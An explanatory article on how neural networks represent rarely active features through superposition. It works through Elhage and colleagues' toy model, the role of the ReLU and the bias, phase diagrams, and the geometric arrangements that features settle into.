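# How neural networks represent rarely active features

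## What does it mean to represent a rarely active feature?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the function does some job well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The function works in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. The most important activation function here is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output, and its width is the number of neurons it contains. The state of a hidden layer of width m on a given input is a list of m numbers, or equally a point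 in a space of m dimensions. Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers.

A layer has a fixed width, but the number of useful features an input could have seems unlimited, and most of them are rare. How a layer represents these features within its fixed width is a basic question in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network mean.

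### Features and their directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network may track, such as "contains a dog" or "is written in French". Its value is zero when the property is absent. A more precise definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network might discover and people have not. The third, which they preferred, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of their own, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The choice of definition matters a good deal for real networks but hardly at all for the small artificial ones below, where the experimenter decides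 what the features are.

Many features are rarely active. A feature's firing probability, p, is the chance that it is non-zero on a random input. Some sources use the sparsity S = 1 − p instead. Most tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model reads) have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, so a feature for him would have a low p. Elhage and colleagues gave a more extreme example, noting that language models contained information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of themselves. Such a person is presumably mentioned in well under one token in a million, which would put p below 0.000001.

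Many features can be active on the same input even when each feature's firing probability p is small. If n features all have the same p, an average of np are active at once. Many experiments in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) used 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active per input, so p was 0.005. The number of features active on a particular input is k.

What would it take for a layer to hold such a feature? The usual assumption is that each feature i has a feature direction w_i, a list of m numbers that is added to the hidden layer, scaled by the feature's value x_i, whenever the feature is active. The state of the layer is then a sum:

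h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real layers look approximately like this for properties that people would recognise. The best-known illustration uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Only the last step, from the features to the layer, has to be linear. A feature such as whether a sentence is about a particular person can depend on the text in an arbitrarily complicated way. A practical reason to expect features to be represented as directions is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, which can pick out a direction in a single step.

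A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a layer represents more than m features as directions, some of those directions must overlap. Superposition is the representation of more features than dimensions in this way, with the network tolerating the overlap.

An early version of this idea appears in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, where Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with weights set by how often each sense occurs. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. To test this, they merged a thousand randomly chosen pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words. The vectors that one standard method produced for these words had an average cosine similarity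 of 0.91 with the predicted sums (1 would mean the same direction). They also recovered about 2,000 shared "discourse atoms", directions that each stand for a topic and of which any one word uses only a few. The modern idea differs in that features switch on and off with the input, whereas all the senses of "tie" are in its vector all the time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) came closer to it in *Zoom In*. They found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detected cars, and saw that the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and guessed that it saves neurons and does little damage as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to check this explanation.

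### The toy model

The network compresses a list of n feature values into m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and is trained to reconstruct the original list from them.

The inputs are synthetic. Each value x_i is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the features are independent of one another. The hidden layer is h = Wx, where W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i of W is exactly the feature direction w_i, so this is the sum above in shorter notation. The output is

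x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped and b is a list of n biases, one for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to make the average of the following loss small:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. It represents the fact that some properties are more useful than others for a real network's task. In one early experiment with n = 20 and m = 5, importance fell by a factor of 0.7 from each feature to the next, so an error on the last feature counted about a thousandth as much as the same error on the first.

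The model is called "tied" because the readout reuses W, which makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. The biases let the network output a sensible constant for features it does not store. They also remove small false signals, a function that matters more later on. The final ReLU is essential because without it, a network of this kind never does better by storing more than m features.

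It helps to write out what the network returns for a single feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split it into parts:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

Here ‖w_i‖ is the length of the direction, and w_i·w_j is the inner product of two directions (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add), which is zero when they are at right angles. The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference, the false signal that other active features add to the readout of feature i because their directions overlap with its own. Suppose two directions of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, so their inner product is 0.5. If feature 1 is active with value 0.8 and feature 2 is absent, the readout for feature 2 still receives 0.4, which remains as an error unless something removes it.

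Researchers use made-up data because nobody has a list of the true features in a trained language model. If they search such a model and find some features, they can't check which are missing or which are artefacts of the search. In the toy model, the true features are the inputs, so researchers can check their findings against them. However, the data contain whatever assumptions the experimenter put in. Elhage and colleagues explicitly assumed that features are sparse, that there are more of them than neurons, and that they differ in importance. They also spread feature values evenly between 0 and 1, a choice they acknowledged was arbitrary. Treating features as independent is perhaps the least realistic choice, since dogs and leashes tend to appear together, and their paper has separate experiments in which features are correlated.

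Later work changes some of these settings. Guo and colleagues gave every feature the same importance and drew the active values from between 0 and 2, so their raw losses are not directly comparable with the original ones. Prieto and colleagues kept the network but used data from real text. Each of their features is the presence or absence, in a Wikipedia passage, of one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. This data is useful because its features are naturally correlated and we still know what they are.

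### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Elhage and colleagues mostly used "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. That leaves open what "represents" requires. Prieto and colleagues gave a stricter definition, under which a set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold. First, the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other, meaning their inner product is nonzero. Second, a single function of the hidden layer, called a decoder, can recover the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

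Features can overlap without being recoverable. If two independent, equally rare features have exactly the same direction, they overlap as much as two directions can, but the layer holds only the sum of their values, so no decoder can determine which of the two was active. The best decoder splits the sum evenly, which leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. The second condition excludes such cases, but only on average over inputs, so a decoder may fail completely on some rare combination of features and still meet it. Strictly, the definition can also apply to a few features in a layer with more dimensions than it needs, but the interesting case is when the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions.

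The description above deliberately leaves out neurons, because superposition and polysemanticity are different. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. For example, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition is such a popular explanation for these neurons that people often treat the two terms as synonyms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses an example with two features in two dimensions to show that they differ.

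If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the first neuron carries feature 1 and the second carries feature 2, so both are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the feature values are 0.8 and 0.3, the two neurons' activations are now about 0.35 and 0.78. Each neuron depends on both features, so each is polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the inner product of the hidden state with the rotated w₁ gives 0.8, and with the rotated w₂ gives 0.3, with no interference. The rotation doesn't change the toy model's output, because WᵀW depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them.

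Superposition does more or less imply polysemantic neurons, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. But finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. The 2024 essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects other ways they can arise. One is the rotated case. A related example is a small ReLU layer that has to multiply two numbers x and y. A natural solution is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Some neurons will then fire when either x or y is large, even though the problem involves only two quantities. A network might also store features non-linearly, or use a dense code, like the binary digits of a number, that has no meaningful features. The essay offers no confirmed case of any of these in a real network, and its guess is that superposition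 accounts for a substantial share of the polysemantic neurons people find. Still, its warning against treating polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition seems right.

### How to tell that a layer represents a feature

In the toy model, the first measure of whether a feature is represented is the length of its direction. The signal term multiplies x_i by ‖w_i‖², so with no interference and no bias the output is correct when the length is 1. If the length is 0, the input value never reaches the hidden layer, and the network can do no better than output the feature's average through the bias. Trained models often come close to one of these extremes. At small widths, Guo and colleagues found one group of features with lengths near 0 and another with lengths of order 1, even though all the features had the same statistics. When the squared lengths are near 0 or 1, their sum is roughly the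 number of features the layer represents.

The length of a feature's vector doesn't show whether the feature has a dimension to itself. To measure that, Elhage and colleagues projected every other feature's vector onto the direction of feature i and added up the squares of the projections. A total of zero means that feature i has a dedicated dimension. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can produce as strong a reading for feature i as the feature itself does.

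Nor does length guarantee that anyone can read the value back. The two features that share one direction both have length 1, and both are useless to the tied readout, which reports each of them whenever the other is active. So one also has to measure the error, and with rare features this needs care. If the network ignores a feature and outputs its average, the mean squared error equals the feature's variance, which for values spread evenly between 0 and 1 is

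p/3 − p²/4

This error is about 0.104 for a feature that is active half the time and about 0.00033 for one that is active on one input in a thousand. A network that doesn't store the rare feature has an error about 300 times smaller than one that doesn't store the common feature, because the rare feature's value is nearly always zero. A low raw error therefore doesn't show that a network has stored a rare feature.

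Dividing the squared error by the feature's variance corrects for rarity. This normalised error is 0 for perfect recovery and 1 for a network that always outputs the feature's average, however rare the feature is. It can exceed 1 if interference makes the readout worse than a constant guess. Prieto and colleagues state their tolerance as an R², which is 1 minus the normalised error, so an R² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the feature's variance unexplained.

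The normalised error and R² both measure how well a particular decoder recovers a feature. The toy model's decoder is Wᵀ followed by a bias and a ReLU, but a different decoder may do better or worse on the same hidden layer. Shi and colleagues warn that a linear decoder can score badly on a feature that a non-linear one recovers almost perfectly, so a poor linear score does not show that the feature is absent.

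## Why can rarely active features share dimensions?

Rarely active features can share dimensions in the toy model because its final ReLU can remove errors that occur when only one feature is active. The remaining errors occur only when two features are active at once, and for rare features those are much less common. Without the ReLU, the model gains nothing by storing more than m features, however rarely they are active.

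### Without the ReLU, sharing never pays

If we delete the ReLU, the output is x′ = WᵀWx + b. Suppose that all features are equally important and that the bias takes care of their averages. The expected loss is then

L = σ² [ Σᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ]

where σ² = p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of one feature. Elhage and colleagues describe a linear model's loss in terms of these two sums. The first measures how much the network loses by not representing features at full length, and the second is the cost of interference. The overlaps enter as squares, so a negative overlap costs as much as a positive one.

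The firing probability p appears only in σ², which multiplies both sums. Making every feature a thousand times rarer therefore makes the loss about a thousand times smaller but doesn't change the best choice of W.

With two features and one hidden dimension, each direction is a single number, so we can check the options by hand. Storing only the first feature (directions 1 and 0) gives a bracket of 1, all from the missing second feature. Storing both at full length, as +1 and −1, removes that error but adds an interference of 2, the same total as storing neither. Shortening both directions to about 0.71 and −0.71 gives 0.5 from each of the two sums, for a total of 1, the same as storing a single feature.

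No other arrangement achieves a lower loss, as *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) shows with a short proof. If A = WᵀW, the bracket equals n minus the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of A, which are the factors by which A stretches space along its main axes. Each eigenvalue contributes at most 1 to this sum, because 2λ − λ² = 1 − (1 − λ)². A has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, because everything passes through m dimensions. The network can therefore reduce the loss by at most m features' worth, however many directions W contains.

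When features differ in importance, the best linear model uses those m units to represent the m most important features. The linear models that Elhage and colleagues trained did this, and the solution did not depend on p.

The tied readout, which has to reuse W, is only part of the problem. Shi and colleagues show that if all n features have directions of length 1, the squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, this minimum is about 4,900, whereas dropping 370 of the features gives an error of only 370. A linear readout with its own weights can reduce the 4,900 to 370, but no lower.

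### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU restored, it helps to sort inputs by how many features are active. Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

where L_k adds up the average loss over every possible set of k active features. Each further term carries another factor of p, so for a fixed number of features the first two terms dominate as p falls. With 20 features and p = 0.01, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 16.5% have exactly one, and fewer than 2% have more.

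L₀ is easy to deal with. When every input is zero, the output for feature i is ReLU(bᵢ), so the only possible error comes from a positive bias. The interesting term is L₁:

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ E[(x − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))²] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ E[ReLU((wᵢ·wⱼ)x + bⱼ)²]

Here E means the average over the active feature's value x. The two sums play the same roles as before, but the interference now sits inside a ReLU. Suppose that feature i is active alone, that wᵢ·wⱼ is negative and that bⱼ is zero. The readout for feature j receives a negative number, and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the right answer. Negative interference is therefore free whenever only one feature is active. (A negative bias can do the same for small positive overlaps, at some cost to the signal.)

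If a network drops a feature, it makes an error every time the feature is active, so the expected error is proportional to p, the probability that the feature is active. If it instead stores the feature opposite another one, it makes an error only when both are active, so the expected error is proportional to p². When p is small enough, storing the feature this way causes less error than dropping it.

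L₀ and L₁ dominate the expansion only when np, the average number of active features, is small; a small p is not enough. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, an average of 50 features are active, so an input with exactly one active feature almost never occurs. The one-feature calculation can still be a good guide if each feature overlaps with only a few others, because then what matters is how many of those few are active. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained models often had this structure. In a layer where every direction overlaps slightly with every other, the errors are sums of many small contributions, and we can learn little about them from the expansion.

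### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which has two independent features, each either 0 or 1. The features' directions are +1 and −1, so the hidden layer holds the single number h = x₁ − x₂. The readouts are ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2.

If neither feature is active, h is 0 and both readouts are 0. If only feature 1 is active, h is 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0. If only feature 2 is active, h is −1 and the readouts are 0 and 1. The readouts are exact in all three cases. If both features are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and both readouts are 0. This case has probability p² and produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the total expected error is 2p². Keeping feature 1 and always outputting zero for feature 2 has an expected error of p.

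Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the normalised error of the shared arrangement is p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p).

| p | Total error, both stored | Total error, one kept | Normalised error, ReLU readout | Normalised error, best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
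| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

By this count, sharing gives a lower error than dropping feature 2 whenever p is below one half. But a network that drops feature 2 can output the feature's average instead of zero, which lowers the error from p to p(1 − p). Sharing then gives a lower error only when p is below one third. The difference hardly matters for rare features, because their p is well below both thresholds.

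The last column shows what happens without the ReLU. The best linear estimate of feature 1 is h/2 plus a small constant. It is too low by about a half when feature 1 is active alone and wrong by about a half when feature 2 is active alone. Both errors need only one active feature, so their frequency falls in proportion to p, just as the feature's variance does. A linear readout therefore leaves half the variance unexplained at every p, even though a ReLU can recover both features almost perfectly from the same hidden number.

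### When is the second feature worth storing?

Elhage and colleagues mapped this two-feature case by experiment. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the results from the rest. The network either left out the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored it opposite the first feature. They called the resulting map a phase diagram, by analogy with the diagrams that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

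A short calculation reproduces the main shape of the map. With the toy model's usual values, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the opposite arrangement makes errors only when both features are active. Each readout is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the square of the smaller value averages 1/6. If the second feature has importance I, the three options cost:

- both features stored in opposite directions: (1 + I)p²/6
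- only the first feature kept: I(p/3 − p²/4)
- only the second feature kept: p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives the lowest loss when I is between 2p/(4 − 5p) and its reciprocal. At p = 0.4, the range is 0.4 to 2.5, so only features of fairly similar importance share. At p = 0.1, the range is roughly 0.06 to 17.5, which covers every importance in the experiment. At p = 4/7, the range shrinks to a single point, and for more common features sharing never gives the lowest loss.

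Elhage and colleagues compared the same kinds of candidate in closed form and found boundaries like those in their trained models. They called the change from one outcome to another a first-order phase change, meaning that the best solution jumps when two loss curves cross. But when only a few fixed candidates are compared, any change in the best one must be a jump, because the comparison includes no intermediate solutions.

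Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, removed this restriction in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension at every setting of the two weights, leaving out the biases. Many of the best solutions resembled the candidates, though not always with the same weights. In one transition, the best weights changed gradually with p, which explains a blurry region in the experimental map.

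McGrath also found a solution that was not on the list. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 0.71 each. The two features then share one direction, as in the earlier case, and each readout returns their average. He called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised it could occur without correlated features.

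When the two features are equally important, the confused solution has a total error of p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, this is always less than the p/3 error from keeping one feature, and it is less than the p²/3 error from storing the two in opposite directions once p exceeds 4/7. With a bias, keeping one feature also gives an error of p/3 − p²/4, so the confused solution loses its advantage over it. For rare features, storing the two in opposite directions still gives a much smaller error.

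### Three features in two dimensions

Three unit vectors in a plane can point 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has an inner product of −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with a positive value x, the three readouts before the ReLU are x, −x/2 and −x/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the output is exact. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

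Two features interfere with each other when they are active at the same time. If features 1 and 2 both have value 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network identifies the right features but halves their values. If their values are 1 and 0.4, the readouts are 0.8, 0 and 0, so the network loses the weaker feature.

The problem is worse when all three features are active, because their directions add up to zero. Adding the same amount to all three values therefore does not change the hidden layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same representation, so no decoder can tell them apart. The same is true of black and white.

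If at most two colours are present, the hidden layer determines the input. The toy model's simple readout still gets the values wrong, as in the example above, but a better decoder could recover them. With three colours present, the error comes from the hidden layer itself, which no longer determines the input.

Rare features are seldom active together. If each of the three features is active independently with probability p = 0.01, exactly one is active on 2.9% of inputs, two or more on 0.03%, and all three on one input in a million. When feature values are 0 or 1, the triangle's total expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features as an opposite pair and giving the third its own dimension has an expected error of 2p², which is higher whenever p is below one third.

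### What training produced in larger models

In Elhage and colleagues' first example, a network had two dimensions to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was active with probability 0.2, it stored only four, as two opposite pairs. At probability 0.1, it stored all five as a pentagon.

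Their experiment with 20 features and five dimensions showed the same progression. With p = 1, the ReLU model behaved like the linear one and kept only the five most important features. As p fell, less important features began to share dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important ones kept dimensions of their own. When features were very rare, all the stored features shared dimensions, including the most important. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions seemed to show the same pattern at a larger scale. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, independently reproduced these basic results.

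Rarity and co-activation usually change together, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two matters. Elhage and colleagues separated them better in another set of experiments, where they trained models with four features, grouped into two pairs, in two dimensions. When the two features of a pair were always active together, training placed them at right angles, and when they were never active together, training placed them in opposite directions. In a larger model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where the features of a set always occurred together, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular and nearly all the overlap was between the sets. We would expect this if the harm from sharing dimensions comes from features being active at the same time.

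### Fractions of a dimension

When features are equally important and equally rare, their arrangements become surprisingly regular. Elhage and colleagues studied this with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They divided 30 by the sum of the squared lengths of all the directions, which gives roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature. As p fell, this number stayed close to 1 and then close to 1/2 over wide ranges of p, rather than decreasing steadily. At the 1/2 plateau, features form opposite pairs, with two features in each dimension.

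To look at features one at a time, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator counts how many features share its direction. A stored feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the triangle has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

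The dimensionalities in the trained models clustered at a handful of fractions, each with its own shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. The 30-dimensional space splits into small blocks at right angles to one another, each holding one of these shapes. Features in different blocks do not interfere, which limits how many errors can pile up on a single readout. The split also explains why some fractions, such as 3/5, are missing. Five points spread over a sphere in three dimensions form a triangle plus an opposite pair perpendicular to it, so the features appear at 2/3 and 1/2.

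Many of the shapes are known from the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere settle as they repel one another. The resemblance arises because, if every stored feature has length 1 and the biases are zero, only the interference in L₁ is left to minimise. Training then amounts to spreading points over a sphere under an unusual kind of repulsion.

It is less obvious why a pentagon would work, because its neighbouring corners are only 72 degrees apart and have a positive overlap, which the ReLU does not remove by itself. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss when exactly one feature is active, which shows how such shapes can still lower the loss. With six features in two dimensions, a square made of two opposite pairs reproduces four features perfectly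 and drops two, giving a loss of about 0.097 if the network outputs the averages of the dropped ones. A pentagon that drops one feature has a loss of 0.062. A hexagon stores all six and reproduces none of them exactly, but its loss is 0.048, about half that of the square. Chen and colleagues also proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss, meaning that small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on it.

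Elhage and colleagues were unsure whether these shapes would appear in real networks. They wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to the toy model. A later note by two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, adds that the clean shapes depend on the set-up. They often become cleaner when the model has more features to fit in and when training lasts longer. The toy model's dimensionality plots are solid, since Redwood Research and OpenAI reproduced them.

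### Other activation functions

The general argument, unlike the shapes, does not depend on the ReLU. It requires a readout that responds much less to a small overlap than to the real signal. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied toy models without a bias in which the final step raises each readout to an odd power, such as its cube. An overlap of 0.1 then produces a false signal of 0.001, while a full signal of 1 stays at 1. Without overlapping directions, such a network can reduce its error by at most an amount proportional to pm, as in the linear model. With overlapping directions, a cube and enough features, they proved that the reduction is proportional to pm³ as long as p is below roughly 1/m³. With ten dimensions and features active on fewer than one input in a thousand, the reduction is larger by a factor on the order of a hundred, although the theorem leaves the constants unspecified.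 For more common features, their upper and lower bounds do not match.

An exact condition for sharing comes from a model with squares. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, trained a network to compute the single number Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network adds up the squares of its m hidden values, plus a bias:

y′ = ‖Wx‖² + b = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xᵢxⱼ + b

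The false signals are the products xᵢxⱼ, which are zero unless both features are active. Squaring therefore has the property that the toy model gets from the ReLU. Scherlis and colleagues assumed independent features with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

L = (K − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where K is the average of xᵢ⁴, the fourth moment. For features scaled in this way it equals the kurtosis, which is high when most of the variation comes from occasional large values. A normal distribution has K = 3.

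At K = 3 the two sums have equal weight, as in the linear model, so sharing gains nothing. When K is 3 or less, the best solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest. When K is above 3, representing features matters more than avoiding interference, and sharing can lower the loss.

Rarity raises K. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values average zero, K equals the kurtosis of those values divided by p. For active values uniformly distributed around zero, K = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. Since no distribution has a kurtosis below 1, any such feature with p below one third has K above 3. But this condition depends on the fourth moment, so a feature that is never exactly zero can also meet it if it occasionally takes very large values.

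Even then, only some of the features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues call the dimensionality Dᵢ a feature's capacity, and they proved that its sum over all features cannot exceed m. In the best solution, features with an importance above a threshold λ get a full dimension each, those below 2λ/(K − 1) get no capacity, and those in between share. With evenly spread values and p = 0.01, K is 180, so features can differ almost ninetyfold in importance and still share. This range narrows as K falls and disappears at K = 3.

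The exact threshold of 3 does not carry over to the ReLU toy model, because this quadratic model computes one number and does not reconstruct its inputs, but the broad pattern is the same. Scherlis and colleagues compared trained versions of both models, using squares, ReLUs and GELUs (a smoothed version of the ReLU). They found that the models switched abruptly between ignoring a feature and giving it a full dimension when features were common, but had a region where features shared dimensions when they were rare.

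The geometry was different, though. In the ReLU toy model, dimensionalities stayed near 1/2, the value for opposite pairs, in much of the region where features shared dimensions. In the quadratic model, they varied smoothly between 0 and 1, and all the features that shared dimensions formed one large block with no small shapes inside it. Changing the activation function and task was enough to make the pairs and polygons disappear, which gives some support to the suspicion that they are peculiar to the original toy model.

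## What do the bias and the activation threshold do?

A ReLU removes negative interference by itself, so opposite pairs and triangles need no bias. Tighter arrangements such as the pentagon also produce positive interference, which the ReLU lets through unchanged. The toy model can reduce this interference with a negative bias, which raises the activation threshold above small false signals. For a feature that the network leaves out, the bias should instead be positive.

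### The bias of a feature that is left out

If a feature's direction has length 0, its output is the constant ReLU(b). For a constant output c, the expected squared error is

E[(x − c)²] = E[x²] − 2c E[x] + c²

The mean squared error is smallest when c = E[x], so the best bias is positive and equal to the feature's mean value. When active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean is p/2 and the error with this bias is the variance, p/3 − p²/4. With a bias of zero, the error is p/3. The best bias therefore reduces the error by p²/4, which is 37.5% of the zero-bias error for a feature that is active half the time but only 0.75% for one with p = 0.01.

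The saving is so small for rare features that training often fails to achieve it. Guo and colleagues derived the same best bias, which is 0.005 for their models, but found that the biases of unrepresented features typically settled at negative values. Once such a bias is negative, the output is zero and small changes to the bias don't affect the loss, so training cannot raise the bias again. A negative bias in a trained model is therefore not evidence that the model has stored the feature.

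### A pentagon with a threshold

A pentagon of stored features is a small example that shows the benefits and drawbacks of a negative bias. The five feature directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have one of about −0.81. In this example, exactly one feature is active, and its value x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

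Without a bias, the network returns x correctly and outputs zero for the two features on the far side. But it also outputs 0.31x for each of the two neighbours, so the expected squared error is 2 × 0.309² × 1/3, or about 0.064. This is only slightly better than storing four features as two opposite pairs and outputting zero for the fifth, which gives an expected squared error of 1/5 × 1/3, or about 0.067.

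With every bias set to −0.2 and the directions lengthened to a squared length of 1.2, the output for the active feature is ReLU(1.2x − 0.2). This is zero when x is below 1/6 and too low by 0.2(1 − x) above that, which gives an expected error of 0.0093. Each neighbour outputs ReLU(0.37x − 0.2), which is positive only when x exceeds 0.54. The two neighbours together contribute 0.0090, so the total is about 0.018, less than a third of the error without a bias.

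The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Bias | Squared length | Error on the active feature | Error on its neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| −0.28 | 1.37 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.016 |

A bias of −0.3 with squared length 1.3 removes nearly all the false signals but distorts the true one more, so it does slightly worse than −0.2 with 1.2. The last row is close to the best possible combination. The second row is the best the pentagon can do without a bias. Without a bias, the directions have to be shorter than 1 to limit interference, but with a negative bias they have to be longer than 1.

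This also explains the low loss of 0.062 that Chen and colleagues found for a pentagon that drops a sixth feature. The dropped feature accounts for 0.049 of it. The other 0.013 is the pentagon's error of about 0.016, multiplied by the 5/6 chance that the active feature is one of its five.

### How long should the directions be?

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the corners of their trained pentagons did not lie on a circle of radius 1. They explained that the models had a slightly negative bias, which cut off noise, and longer weights, which compensated for the bias, and gave the relation as ‖wᵢ‖ = 1/(1 − bᵢ).

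The explanation is right, but the formula does not fit the toy model as usually written. For an input of full strength, x = 1, the output before the ReLU is ‖w‖² + b. It equals 1 when

‖w‖² = 1 − b

With b = −0.2, the squared length should be 1.2 and the length about 1.10, but the published formula gives a length of 0.83. At one point the paper writes the model with −b instead of +b, so b may stand for the size of the threshold. With b = 0.2, the formula gives a length of 1.25, which is too long because a full-strength input would produce an output of 1.36 instead of 1. The formula is approximately correct if b is the size of the threshold and the left side is the squared length, since 1/(1 − b) is close to 1 + b when b is small.

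Getting full-strength inputs exactly right is not the best policy either, because most inputs are weaker. Let t = −b be the size of the threshold and let the squared length be 1 + d. If we ignore the few signals too weak to cross the threshold, the output is too low by t − dx. The average of (t − dx)² is smallest when

d = t E[x] / E[x²]

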